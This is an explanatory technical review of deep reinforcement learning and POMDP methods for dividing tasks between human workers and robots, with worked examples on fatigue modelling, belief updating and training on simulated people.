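# Deep reinforcement learning for dividing tasks between humans and robots, with training on simulated people

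## Dividing work between people and robots, and how a policy is learned

Task allocation in a human-robot team means deciding which person or robot does which task, and when. A foreman or a fixed rota can do this, but workers tire and robots break down, so researchers have instead looked for an allocation policy, which is a rule that uses current information about the team and the work to choose the next assignment. Deep reinforcement learning is one way to obtain such a policy. It trains a neural network by trial and error, often on simulated people first, because training takes too many trials to run them all with real people.

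On a small production line with two workers and two mobile robots, parts arrive in batches, and a worker or robot must carry them to a welding station, load the machine, run it and take the finished pieces away. A heavy batch might arrive while one robot is charging and the other is at the far end of the hall. One worker is welding, and the other is free but has been lifting for forty minutes. Sending the free worker gets the batch moving at once. Waiting for a robot delays it by two minutes but leaves the worker fresher for a job that only a person can do. This choice is an allocation decision, and a line like this may require hundreds of them in a shift. Xue, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Safe reinforcement learning with online filtering for fatigue-predictive human-robot task planning*, study a simulated line of this kind and split each decision into two steps. The first selects the next task,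 and the second uses a rule to assign it to the nearest available worker or robot.

Speed is the obvious criterion for such decisions, often measured as makespan, the total time from the start of the first task to the end of the last, but it is rarely the only one. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, also include workers' health and the quality of the work. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one method that weighs makespan against energy expenditure and mental workload, and another that weighs cycle time against the fatigue of either the whole team or one individual. A plan that spares the team on average may still wear out one of its members. Safety can be weighed against output or set as a limit. Xue and colleagues take the stricter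 approach and exclude any task that they predict will push a worker past a fatigue limit, however much time it would save.

A fixed assignment can do well on all of these counts while the conditions behind it hold. On the line above, "workers weld, robots carry" is a sensible rule until a robot fails or a worker slows down. People also change in less visible ways. Xue and colleagues point out that the same person's sensitivity to fatigue varies from day to day with sleep and working conditions. Even quite sophisticated planners have ignored such changes. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026) identifies two, one for taking products apart and one that schedules assembly by deep reinforcement learning. Both assume that people work in the same way throughout, which keeps the computation manageable but leaves out people's fatigue and learning.

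### From Fitts's lists to adaptive automation

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than mobile robots. Ten American psychologists led by Paul Fitts addressed it in a research plan for air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which listed what each did better. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store of old ones, reasoning inductively and making judgments. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Later writers called this scheme MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines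 are better at".

Fitts and colleagues warned, alongside their lists, that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) observe that the line between human and robot capacities has become less distinct as AI models have grown more powerful. Other advice in the 1951 report has held up better. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors, liable to become bored and inattentive when inactive for long, and recommended that machines should in general monitor people rather than the reverse. They also wanted people working together to share the load equitably, because they thought a system fails if it overloads one person.

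The lists are a poor basis for assigning work because they compare a typical person with a typical machine only once. Inagaki (2003) points out in *Adaptive Automation* that an operator who is better than the machine at some function may lose that advantage after long hours or under time pressure, so the designer has to decide "who does what and when". In his example, airline pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, often give both to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. If each of these two functions had to stay with either the pilot or the automation for the whole flight, only four designs would be possible, and none of them is practical.

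Adaptive automation shifts functions between person and machine during the work, according to a criterion such as the operator's workload or performance. If a change of wind forces a crew onto a runway without equipment for automatic landing, the pilots must take over from the autopilot, but Inagaki does not count this as adaptive because no rule about workload or performance prompted the change. The idea emerged in 1974 from a University of Illinois project on artificial intelligence in cockpits, sponsored by the US Air Force. The investigators found that pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. William Rouse, who did much of the early work, later described the principle as using automation only when a person's performance needs support.

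Experiments followed, many of them under a US Navy programme. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), who took part in the work, recount its history in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. They credit adaptive automation with at least partly reducing three known problems of automation: unbalanced mental workload, complacency, and a weaker grasp of the current situation. They consider it unresolved whether the system or the user should decide when to adapt.

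### A worked case: the rescue robot

*Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) illustrates such a criterion with a model small enough to calculate by hand, in which one operator drives one search-and-rescue robot. Each task can run at several levels of autonomy. In way-point navigation, for instance, the operator sets points on a map and the robot drives between them. Reallocating a task in this model therefore usually means changing its level of autonomy rather than handing over the whole task.

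The model estimates the operator's cognitive task load from the time spent occupied, the number of switches between tasks, and the kind of mental processing that recent tasks required. Some combinations count as trouble: overload, underload, loss of vigilance, and "cognitive lock-up", in which a person stays fixed on one task and neglects the rest. When the operator's load enters one of these regions, the program generates the possible allocations, discards the infeasible ones and scores what remains:

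utility = (load preference + switching preference) / 2

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The load preference is 1 if the model predicts neither overload nor underload under the new allocation. For overload, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over 300 seconds. For underload, the same fall takes 900 seconds, because boredom takes longer to cause harm. The switching preference, averaged over the operator's tasks, is 1 for a task that stays as it is, 0.5 if the robot takes on more of it, 0.2 if the operator does, and 0 if the task is entirely new to the operator. A change made within 300 seconds of the last one lowers the switching preference by up to a further 0.25.

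Suppose the operator has four tasks, there has been no recent change, and shifting all four by one level would end the overload or underload. An overloaded operator gets relief almost at once, because the shift scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, while staying put starts at (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and drops from there. For an underloaded operator, the shift means taking on more work, so it scores only (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Staying put does not fall below 0.6 until nine minutes have passed, so the operator remains underloaded for that long before getting work back.

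Giele and colleagues tried the model on thirteen people, who explored a virtual office building after an earthquake and mapped victims and obstacles. Twelve of them completed three fifteen-minute sessions and one completed a single session. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the timing of the reallocations at 2.65 and their appropriateness at only 2.10. The operators' load tended to change in the predicted direction. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.43 for time occupied, 0.32 for level of processing and 0.29 for task switching, though the last fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also found it hard to trust the model and disliked having no control over the allocation. Giele and colleagues report no comparison with a fixed allocation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model improved the team's work.

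Part of the difficulty may come from the numbers, which Giele and colleagues took from the literature and adjusted on pilot data, and from applying the same load boundaries to everyone. They suggest that such models should ideally become self-learning. The score also ranks allocations by their predicted effect on load, without including the situation each would leave the team in half an hour later.

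### Three settings

The rescue robot belongs to one of several kinds of human-robot team, and results from one kind do not automatically apply to another. Three settings recur in the research.

In the first, a worker and a robot share a bench, the tasks are short, and the two can get in each other's way. Merlo and colleagues give the example of putting a screwdriver and a wrench into a drawer. Only the person can open the drawer, so the robot can't start either of its tasks until the drawer is open. Their program also keeps the robot away from the wrench while the person is holding the screwdriver, since both might otherwise reach the drawer at the same time. Kitting, which means collecting parts for a later assembly, is similar. One system in the review by Lagomarsino and colleagues divides the picking between worker and robot by balancing total completion time against the strain of the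 worker's posture, and revises its plan after each pick the person completes.

A production line or warehouse has several people and robots spread over a floor, so distance now matters. The queue matters too, because a decision about one batch changes who is free for the next. Fatigue also builds up over a shift. Xue and colleagues study this setting, which is also that of the two workers and two robots above.

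In the third setting, operators supervise several robots, perhaps from another room, and step in when one needs help, so human attention is the scarce resource. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, study assistive robots that wait for a person's help after failing at a task. Their method estimates each operator's capabilities, updates the estimate after every rescue, and assigns each new failure to the operator with the highest expected reward, which also accounts for urgency and current workload. In simulations and user studies it beat random allocation, a weak baseline, with less idle time for the robots and a more even spread of work. Supervision can also consist largely of watching, which Fitts and colleagues thought people did badly.

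### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-set scores of a model like Giele's with a numerical reward, and a program learns by trial and error which assignments earn more of it. The problem is usually framed as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the team is in some state, the policy picks an action, a reward follows, and the team moves to a new state with a certain probability. On the small production line, the state would include the position of each worker and robot, the waiting batches, the condition of the machines and each worker's fatigue. An action is an assignment, such as "robot 2 fetches the next batch". The designer chooses the reward, perhaps a point for every finished piece, minus a penalty for each minute of delay and a larger one for overwork. An MDP requires that the current state be fully known and contain everything relevant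 to predicting the next one. This is a strong assumption for fatigue, which nobody can measure directly.

The aim is not the largest next reward but the largest return, the sum of rewards from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that sending the tired worker to the heavy batch earns 5 now but only 2 at the next step, because the same worker is then too slow at the welding machine. Waiting for the robot earns 4 now and 5 at the next step. With γ = 0.9 and no later rewards, sending the worker returns 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 and waiting returns 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5. Waiting is therefore better, though a rule based only on the next reward would send the worker.

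The value of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. If the Q-values of the best possible policy were known, the right assignment would always be the one with the highest value. A program can keep these values in a table for a very small problem, but a production line has far too many combinations of positions, queues and fatigue levels. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network, which can apply what it has learned about one state to similar ones.

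Deep Q-learning, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2013, trains a network to estimate Q. After each assignment, the program compares the network's estimate with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. It then adjusts the network to shrink the gap. The target is itself partly an estimate, only slightly better informed than the one it corrects, so learning can become unstable. To make learning more stable, the program stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, so that consecutive training examples are less alike. It also computes the targets with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. During training, it picks some assignments at random because it can't learn the value of options it never tries. The method suits problems with distinct choices, which task allocation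 usually involves, and Xue and colleagues use a descendant of it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, adjusts the policy directly. Its network gives each possible assignment a probability. The program runs the current policy for a while, then calculates each assignment's advantage, which is how much better or worse things turned out than a separate estimate of the state's value had predicted. It raises the probability of assignments with a positive advantage and lowers the others. One lucky batch of experience could pull the policy a long way in a bad direction, so PPO limits each update by clipping. Once the ratio of an assignment's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the score being optimised. If the policy sent the robot with probability 0.30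 and this went well, raising that probability above 0.36 brings no further gain until the program has gathered new experience. Clipping makes learning steadier, but it takes many small steps.

Both methods need many trials. The effects of an assignment may appear only an hour later, mixed with those of every assignment in between, and the same choice can turn out well one day and badly the next, so a single outcome carries little information. The program also has to try poor assignments to learn that they are poor. Deep Q-learning can reuse old experience, while PPO largely discards each batch after a few passes. On a real line, every trial would take up working time and tire somebody. Xue and colleagues regard real-world studies of lines with several participants as costly and complex, and built their line in a physics simulator instead, modeling it on a real factory and using equations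 for the workers' fatigue.

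## Allocation as a decision problem with hidden human states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the current state need not be fully known. The team's true state still changes with every assignment, but the policy receives only observations whose probabilities depend on that state.

Formally, a POMDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ⟩. For the line with two workers and two robots, its elements could be as follows.

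| Element | Meaning | On the production line |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states | Positions, queue, machine condition, and each worker's fatigue and skill |
| A | Possible actions | "Robot 2 fetches the next batch", "worker 1 rests" |
| T(s, a, s′) | Probability that action a turns state s into s′ | Another heavy batch probably makes worker 1 more tired |
| R(s, a) | Reward | A point per finished piece, minus penalties for delay and overwork |
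| O | Possible observations | A good or faulty weld, the time it took, a heart-rate reading |
| Z(s′, a, o) | Probability of observation o after action a has led to s′ | A tired welder produces more faulty welds than a fresh one |
| γ | Discount factor | How much a piece finished in an hour counts now |

Without O and Z, this is an ordinary MDP. Z is usually the hardest element to specify when modelling a person, because it requires estimating how much more often people make mistakes when tired, which varies from person to person.

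### What the policy receives and what it has to infer

Cameras and machine logs give the robots' positions and battery charge and the progress of each task, all with negligible error. People's fatigue, workload, skill, trust in the robot and intention (the job they are about to turn to) are hidden. These show only through noisy signs such as mistakes, response times and heart rate, each of which has several possible causes. For example, a worker may respond slowly because they are tired, being careful or listening to a colleague.

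The hidden quantities also change at different speeds. Intention can change within seconds, while fatigue builds over minutes or hours and fades with rest. Skill grows over weeks, and trust may collapse after one serious failure. A model that treats them all as a single "human state" will get at least some of these transitions wrong.

*Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* distinguishes three closely related quantities: workload, the demand a task imposes; perceived strain, the effort a worker reports in response; and fatigue, a later result of sustained effort. A measurement of one is therefore weak evidence about another. Signals from the brain, muscles and heart need special sensors, cleaning and calibration for the task, and their relation to effort and fatigue varies between people and settings. For these reasons, the study relies on workers' own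 ratings, which they can give repeatedly during work and rest.

One comparison suggests that an allocation policy's gain from such signs can be modest. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, used records of nine people working on a NASA computer test. The test involved tracking a target, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering radio messages all at once, and automation could take over a job. They trained policies on these records with different inputs and estimated from the same records how well each would do. The policy given only task information achieved about 59% of the improvement over random decisions achieved with the full set of inputs. Adding physiological data raised this to about 73%, and adding an estimate of the person's workload as well accounted for the rest. But adding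 the workload estimate to task information alone slightly lowered the result, and using only the workload estimate did worse than random.

These estimates come from the records of nine people, so the exact shares mean little. They also do not show that workload is unimportant, because task information already partly reflects it. For example, a gauge that has been out of range for ten seconds is a sign that the operator is busy.

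### Updating a belief

Since the policy can't act on the hidden state, it acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o)

The sum over all the old states s updates the old belief for the expected effects of the action, such as tiring or resting. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

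Suppose a worker is fresh with probability 0.7 and tired with probability 0.3. A fresh worker fails at a task one time in ten, a tired worker four times in ten, and the robot succeeds 75% of the time. The worker's expected success is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

which beats the robot's 0.75, so the worker gets the task, and makes an error. Assume that one short task leaves the worker's state unchanged. A tired worker and an error had a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and a fresh worker and an error 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The belief in "tired" is now 0.12/0.19 = 0.63. Expected success falls to 0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.6 = 0.71, and the next task goes to the robot.

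A success would have lowered the belief that the worker is tired only from 0.30 to 0.22, because tired workers usually succeed too. The one error raised it by more than four times as much. With these numbers, the worker is the better choice whenever that belief is below 0.5.

The worker rests while the robot works. If a tired worker recovers with probability 0.2 during each robot task, the estimated probability that the worker is tired drops from 0.63 to 0.51 after one task and 0.40 after two, so the worker gets the third task. This drop comes entirely from the assumed recovery rate, and the system makes no observations of the worker during the rest that could reveal an error in it. If the true rate were 0.05, the probability after two tasks would still be 0.57, and the robot should have done the third task too.

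### Assignments as a source of information

Besides getting the work done, an assignment changes the worker's condition and determines whether any evidence about that condition becomes available. Giving the task to the robot lets the worker recover but yields no evidence about their condition.

This matters most where rest makes no difference. Suppose the numbers are the same, but the hidden states are "trained" and "untrained" for the job. After the error, the belief in "untrained" is 0.63 and the robot takes over. The robot's tasks provide no information about the worker, so the belief stays at 0.63. A policy that optimizes only for the next task will therefore not use the worker again that shift, even though there is still a 37% chance that the worker is trained and better than the robot.

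A policy that looks further ahead may give the worker another try. The try lowers expected success on that task by 0.04, and one success would not change the decision, since it lowers the belief in "untrained" only to 0.53. Two in a row lower it to 0.43, where the worker is the better choice. Suppose the policy stops trying the worker at the first failure but keeps the worker on after two successes. On average, the tries then lose about 0.047 successes and gain about 0.011 on each later task, so the gain exceeds the loss if at least five more tasks follow. Information has value here only because it can change a later assignment, and an optimal policy for the POMDP accounts for that value without a curiosity bonus.

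*Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) describes a robot whose only objective was to gain information. A person had to teach a simulated robot which of three balls to place at which distance from another, using only the space bar to signal approval. The hidden state included the task and the reason for a press. The model assumed a 0.5% chance of a mistaken press at each half-second step. The robot could light up a ball to check whether it was the right one. It looked 2.5 seconds ahead, chose the action expected to leave the least uncertainty (measured as entropy), and stopped once one task had a probability above 0.98. With 22 people as teachers, the robot inferred tasks accurately despite mistaken presses. Woodward and Wood had set the probabilities of a press by intuition, which was workable for three balls and one key.

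On a factory floor, learning through assignments has a drawback not included in the arithmetic above. Finding out whether someone is tired may mean giving a heavy job to a person who probably is. Asking is easier on the worker, though questions interrupt people and take up communication capacity. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), each agent holds beliefs about the unseen parts of its surroundings and about the tasks its partners have taken on, and uses dialogue to narrow them down.

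### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The best policy for a POMDP assigns an action to every possible belief. With two hidden states, a belief is a single probability, and the policy can choose an action by comparing it with a threshold such as 0.5. Six workers, each with one of three fatigue levels and one of three skill levels, have 9⁶ = 531,441 joint hidden states, and describing a belief over them takes almost as many numbers. Treating the workers as independent shortens the description, but the policy still has to cover every combination of beliefs about them.

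Even one worker and one robot produce a large decision problem. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) models one worker, one robot and one new task at a time. The new task, the worker's current job and the robot's current job each have three priority levels and three durations, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. Four kinds of task, four ways of being committed to it, four distances between worker and robot and nine emotional states bring the total to 419,904. The robot has eight actions and, in the simulation, three possible observations, so each step has 24 branches, and planning ten steps ahead involves about 63 trillion sequences.

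Approximation is therefore unavoidable. One common method, QMDP, first solves the problem as if the state were visible and then averages the resulting action values over the current belief. This assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. QMDP accounts for the risk that the worker is untrained, but it would never assign a task just to find out whether the worker is trained, because it places no value on what an assignment reveals. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), which combines deep reinforcement learning with beliefs represented as weighted sample states, uses QMDP in its deep-learning experiments and notes that planning over future beliefs would reduce the resulting bias.

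Yusuf and colleagues use a cruder shortcut. They too solve the fully visible problem first, but then add each state's probability to the total for the action that would be best in that state, and choose the action with the largest total. In the worked example, this voting method chooses the same action as maximizing expected success, because the worker is 0.15 better than the robot when fresh and 0.15 worse when tired. The two can differ when one mistake is worse than the other. If a tired worker risked injury, a 0.4 probability of "tired" could be reason enough to send the robot, but voting would still send the worker.

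### Belief, memory or reconstruction

Deep reinforcement learning offers three replacements for the exact solution, which differ in what the network receives. In the first, the network receives the belief itself, so the beliefs become the states of a new, ordinary MDP. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated person and an AI agent in a maze of 64 cells. The pair have to complete nine subtasks, and either can complete a subtask by reaching its cell. The agent receives the person's position but has to infer which subtask the person is heading for.

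The program infers the person's goal using a simple model of human behaviour. With probability q, the simulated person takes the best step towards the goal, and otherwise moves in a random direction. With q = 0.9 and four directions, the probability of the best step is 0.925, because the random move can also be the best one. After each move, the program computes how likely that move was under each possible goal, multiplies by the old belief and rescales. Once the person completes a subtask, earlier moves no longer indicate the next goal. The program then uses simulation to predict which remaining subtask the person would reach next. Because people don't always choose sensibly, it mixes this prediction with an even spread over the remaining subtasks, in proportions set by a second parameter, α.

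The network's input is 22 numbers: four coordinates, nine markers for completed subtasks and nine probabilities for the person's goal. Lin and colleagues prove that this belief state is Markov, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. They could therefore train the agent with a variant of deep Q-learning entirely in advance, using simulated beliefs and people. The approach is meant to prepare the agent for many kinds of person, but in the reported experiment they trained it with q set to 0.9 and α to 0.5, then varied these values to test how well the trained policy performed.

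Each completed subtask added 100 points and each step subtracted 2. The trained policy averaged 775.2 points, compared with 768.5 for choosing the action most likely to be best, 764.5 for a method like QMDP, and 763.1 for treating the most likely goal as certain. Its lead grew when the simulated person chose subtasks less rationally.

Another of their comparisons tested how much the trained policy depends on its belief about the person's goal. The policy scored 776.1 when given the true goal at every step and 773.4 when given no information about the goal. Even the lower score was higher than any rival achieved with the true goal. Most of the policy's advantage must therefore come from how it learned to plan, and very little from inferring intentions correctly. The maze may understate the value of correct inference, since either partner can do any job and a wrong guess wastes only a few steps.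 A wrong guess could matter much more where only one particular person can do the next job.

A second option is to use a recurrent network, which keeps a set of internal numbers as its memory and updates them after every observation. Three slow welds in a row can then affect the next assignment even though no single one would. The network learns its own summary of the past, so it needs no explicit Z while the policy is running. However, nobody can read a probability of fatigue from that summary or correct an assumption about recovery without retraining the network.

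The third option reconstructs the hidden or delayed quantities and passes the result to the policy. *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams under Team Heterogeneity* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with an estimate of fatigue that uses hours worked and cognitive ability. A reconstruction is easier to use than a full belief but may lose the uncertainty. If the output is just "fresh", the policy can't distinguish a 55% chance that the person is fresh from a 99% chance, and looking for more evidence is worthwhile only in the first case.

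### Tasks of unequal length

The formulation so far treats every decision as one step, but a weld may take two minutes and a delivery ten. A semi-Markov decision process allows actions of varying duration. If a task takes τ minutes and γ is the discount per minute, the value of assigning it is

r + γ^τ V(s′)

where r is the reward from the task, discounted to its start, and V(s′) is the value of the situation afterwards. Suppose a two-minute task earns 3, a ten-minute task earns 5, and either leaves the line in a situation worth 20. With γ = 0.95, the short task is worth 3 + 0.95² × 20 = 21.1 and the long one 5 + 0.95¹⁰ × 20 = 17.0. Counting each as a single step gives 22 and 24, and so reverses the choice.

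Duration also affects the belief about fatigue, because ten minutes of lifting tire a person more than two, and ten minutes of rest restore more. Task times are uncertain because a tired worker is slower, so an unexpectedly long task is another sign of fatigue. Yusuf and colleagues instead use equal time steps and include the number of steps remaining in each job in the state, which keeps the equations simple but adds states.

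### One allocator or many

A central allocator gathers all reports and makes all assignments. It can avoid sending two robots to the same batch, but the number of possible joint assignments grows quickly. Four free team members and ten waiting tasks allow 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 joint assignments, even if each member gets exactly one task. The allocator also depends on every report arriving in time.

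In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, each team member acts on its own observations, and all members share one reward. *Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) uses this formulation for teams of robots, in which each robot uses its own observations to select a task and some tasks need several robots at once. Each member is uncertain about what the others know as well as about the world. For example, a robot that has just watched an operator make three mistakes has reason not to ask that operator for help, but a robot elsewhere on the site has not seen the mistakes and may ask.

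A common compromise is to train centrally and act locally. During training in a simulator, a network that scores decisions receives the full state, including what would be hidden in practice, while the policies receive only the information each team member would have. Real people can't supply this full state. The scoring network is no longer needed after training. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CommHG, a system that combines central training and local action with semi-Markov decisions and lets robots ask human operators about their availability.

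### What recent work treats as hidden

Researchers who use the language of partial observability have quite different unknowns in mind. The table compares four systems from 2025 and 2026.

| Work | Hidden from the policy | Evidence about it | Taken as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The person's next subtask | The person's movements | The form of the behaviour model, including q and α |
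| Yusuf and colleagues | The worker's motivation and aggression | Speed of movement | Current jobs, distance, and how speed relates to emotion |
| Xue and colleagues | How fast each worker tires and recovers | Repeated fatigue readings | Fatigue itself, apart from random noise |
| Yuan and colleagues (CommHG) | Distant tasks, robots and operators | Local sensing and messages, which may be late or missing | Each member's own state, including an operator's own fatigue |

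Yusuf and colleagues model the worker's mental state in the most detail, with three levels each of motivation and aggression. The robot can respond by encouraging the worker, requesting help, taking the task itself or moving further away. Aggression matters mainly for safety, so the cost function penalises closeness more heavily when the worker seems aggressive, because a sudden movement could then bring the worker's arm within the robot's reach. The full model infers these emotions from the position and speed of the body and its joints, but the simulation uses only three levels of walking or working speed. Low speed gives an 80% probability that motivation and aggression are both low, medium speed a 70% probability that both are at the middle level, and high speed a 70% probability that both are high.

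In the simulated run, the robot handles three tasks over twenty steps. It encourages the worker before requesting help with a joint task, and again before a task that only a person can do. Either could do the third task, and the robot takes it itself.

The run shows little more than that the equations produce sensible-looking behaviour. Yusuf and colleagues chose rough parameters for demonstration and warn against using them in practice without validation. The link between speed and emotion is the weakest part of the model. It makes motivation and aggression rise and fall together, so the robot can hardly tell a keen worker, with whom it should work closely, from an angry one, from whom it should keep its distance. The model also omits fatigue, so a worker who slows down after three hours of lifting would probably appear unmotivated and receive encouragement when they needed rest.

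Allocation methods also differ in what they assume about trust and skill. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe one allocator that treats the person's trust at the previous step as perfectly observable. They describe another that learns a person's capabilities from the outcomes of that person's tasks, as does the failure-recovery method of Genua and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues' 2024 system allows for noisy fatigue readings but assumes that people's skills are known in advance and stay fixed during the operation.

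Researchers usually assume that fatigue can be measured well. Xue and colleagues' policy receives the true simulated fatigue plus random noise centred on zero, and the main unknowns are the rates at which fatigue rises and falls. In CommHG, each operator's policy receives that operator's exact fatigue. These assumptions are convenient in a simulator, which has to compute fatigue anyway. No sensor on a real line reports the true value, and real sensors' errors may not be centred on zero. While fatigue is steady, averaging 25 readings cuts the typical random error to a fifth of a single reading's, but it does not reduce a constant bias. If a sensor always reads 0.1 too low for one worker on a scale from 0 to 1, the belief will narrow around the wrong value as readings accumulate.

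## The case for training on simulated people first

A deep reinforcement learning policy learns from the results of its own assignments and needs a great many of them. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000,000 training samples for a system that divides camera views between two operators. At one decision a minute, a million decisions would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

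The figure would be higher still for that task. The system changes the division only between rounds of watching, about every two minutes, and each decision occupies two people, so a million decisions would take about 67,000 hours of people's time. In the experiment that Jo and colleagues ran with real participants, 16 pairs each completed 24 rounds, for a total of 384.

Much of the training time would also be spent on poor assignments. Urrea (2025), in *Hybrid Deep Learning-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Human-Robot Task Allocation*, trained a form of deep Q-learning over 1,000 simulated episodes. At first the system chose one assignment in ten at random, and this share shrank by 0.5% after each episode. If every episode had 2,500 assignments, as in the later evaluation, about 50,000 training assignments were deliberately random. The other assignments in the first episodes were probably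 little better, because the network had not yet learned anything.

A poor assignment can injure somebody on a real line but harms nobody in simulation. Some of the policies that Xue and colleagues tested still overworked people after training. With one worker and two robots, a version of PPO with a separate cost for overwork broke the fatigue limit an average of once per production order. Even in the mild experiment of Jo and colleagues, some participants had to stop because their brain-signal headsets gave them headaches.

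Simulated people also make it easier to compare policies, and this would be true even if real trials were cheap and safe. A simulated worker can repeat a shift from the same starting state, with the same robot failure, under a different policy. Any difference in output must then come from the policy or from chance, and enough repetitions average out the chance. A real person would start the second shift with more practice and a different night's sleep. A simulator can also produce rare combinations on demand, such as two failed robots and an exhausted welder.

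The case for training on simulated people first is strong when the alternative is training from scratch on live workers. It is weaker compared with methods that need fewer trials, such as Bayesian methods that estimate a few numbers about each worker. It also doesn't establish where the simulated people should come from, and their quality varies widely.

### Equations for a worker

The simplest simulated worker is little more than a number that rises during work and falls during rest. In the fatigue-recovery model of Xue and colleagues, fatigue F runs from 0 to 1 and changes at each time step:

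work: F becomes F + (1 − F)(1 − e^(−λ))

rest: F becomes F × e^(−μ)

Each step of work raises fatigue, F, by a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to 1, so fatigue rises quickly in a fresh worker and slowly in a tired one. The rate λ depends on the job. The table lists some of the values Xue and colleagues chose and the number of steps a fresh worker would take to reach F = 0.9.

| Job | λ | Steps from F = 0 to F = 0.9 |
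|---|---|---|
| Starting a welding station's control program | 0.03 | 77 |
| Putting a flange into a cage | 0.12 | 19 |
| Putting a bent duct into a cage | 0.18 | 13 |
| Loading a flange at a welding station | 0.36 | 6.4 |
| Loading a bent duct at a welding station | 0.45 | 5.1 |

Recovery is much slower. Fatigue halves in 46 steps when a worker is free or waiting (μ = 0.015), and in 116 steps when the worker is walking (μ = 0.006), which counts as a weak form of rest.

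Fatigue then slows the worker down. The model multiplies the normal task time by 1 + 0.3 ln(1 + F), so a worker at F = 0.9 is about 19% slower and a ten-minute job takes 11.9 minutes. The logarithm limits the slowdown, which is only 21% even at F = 1. Fatigue has no effect on mistakes in these equations. Xue and colleagues also vary each task time randomly, with a standard deviation of 10%, and add travel time.

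Under the work equation, one step of putting flanges into a cage adds 0.113 to the fatigue of a fresh worker but only 0.011 to that of a worker already at 0.9. A policy with a penalty for total fatigue would therefore tend to give the job to the more tired worker, and the small slowdown from fatigue does little to discourage this. Xue and colleagues set a fixed limit on each person's fatigue, which prevents the worst cases, but adding a penalty for total fatigue could still create the same incentive below that limit.

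Modelling skill requires a curve that shortens task time with practice, the opposite of fatigue. In a common learning curve, the nth repetition takes n^(−b) times as long as the first. With b = 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the time by about 20%, so a job that takes 10 minutes at first takes 8 minutes the second time, 6.4 the fourth and 5.1 the eighth. If the worker's fatigue has reached F = 0.9 by the eighth repetition, the job takes 6.1 minutes, and an observer with only a stopwatch can't separate the learning from the fatigue.

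People also forget between shifts. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes two competing forms for the forgetting curve, a power law and a sum of two exponentials with a constant. It also describes a model in which boredom makes performance decay exponentially. For tiredness over days, it uses SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), which gives each person a mental reserve that drains at a constant rate while they are awake and refills during sleep. SAFTE then adjusts performance for the body clock and for grogginess after waking. It can represent a bad night's sleep or an early shift, while the equations of Xue and colleagues represent the lifting done since the shift began.

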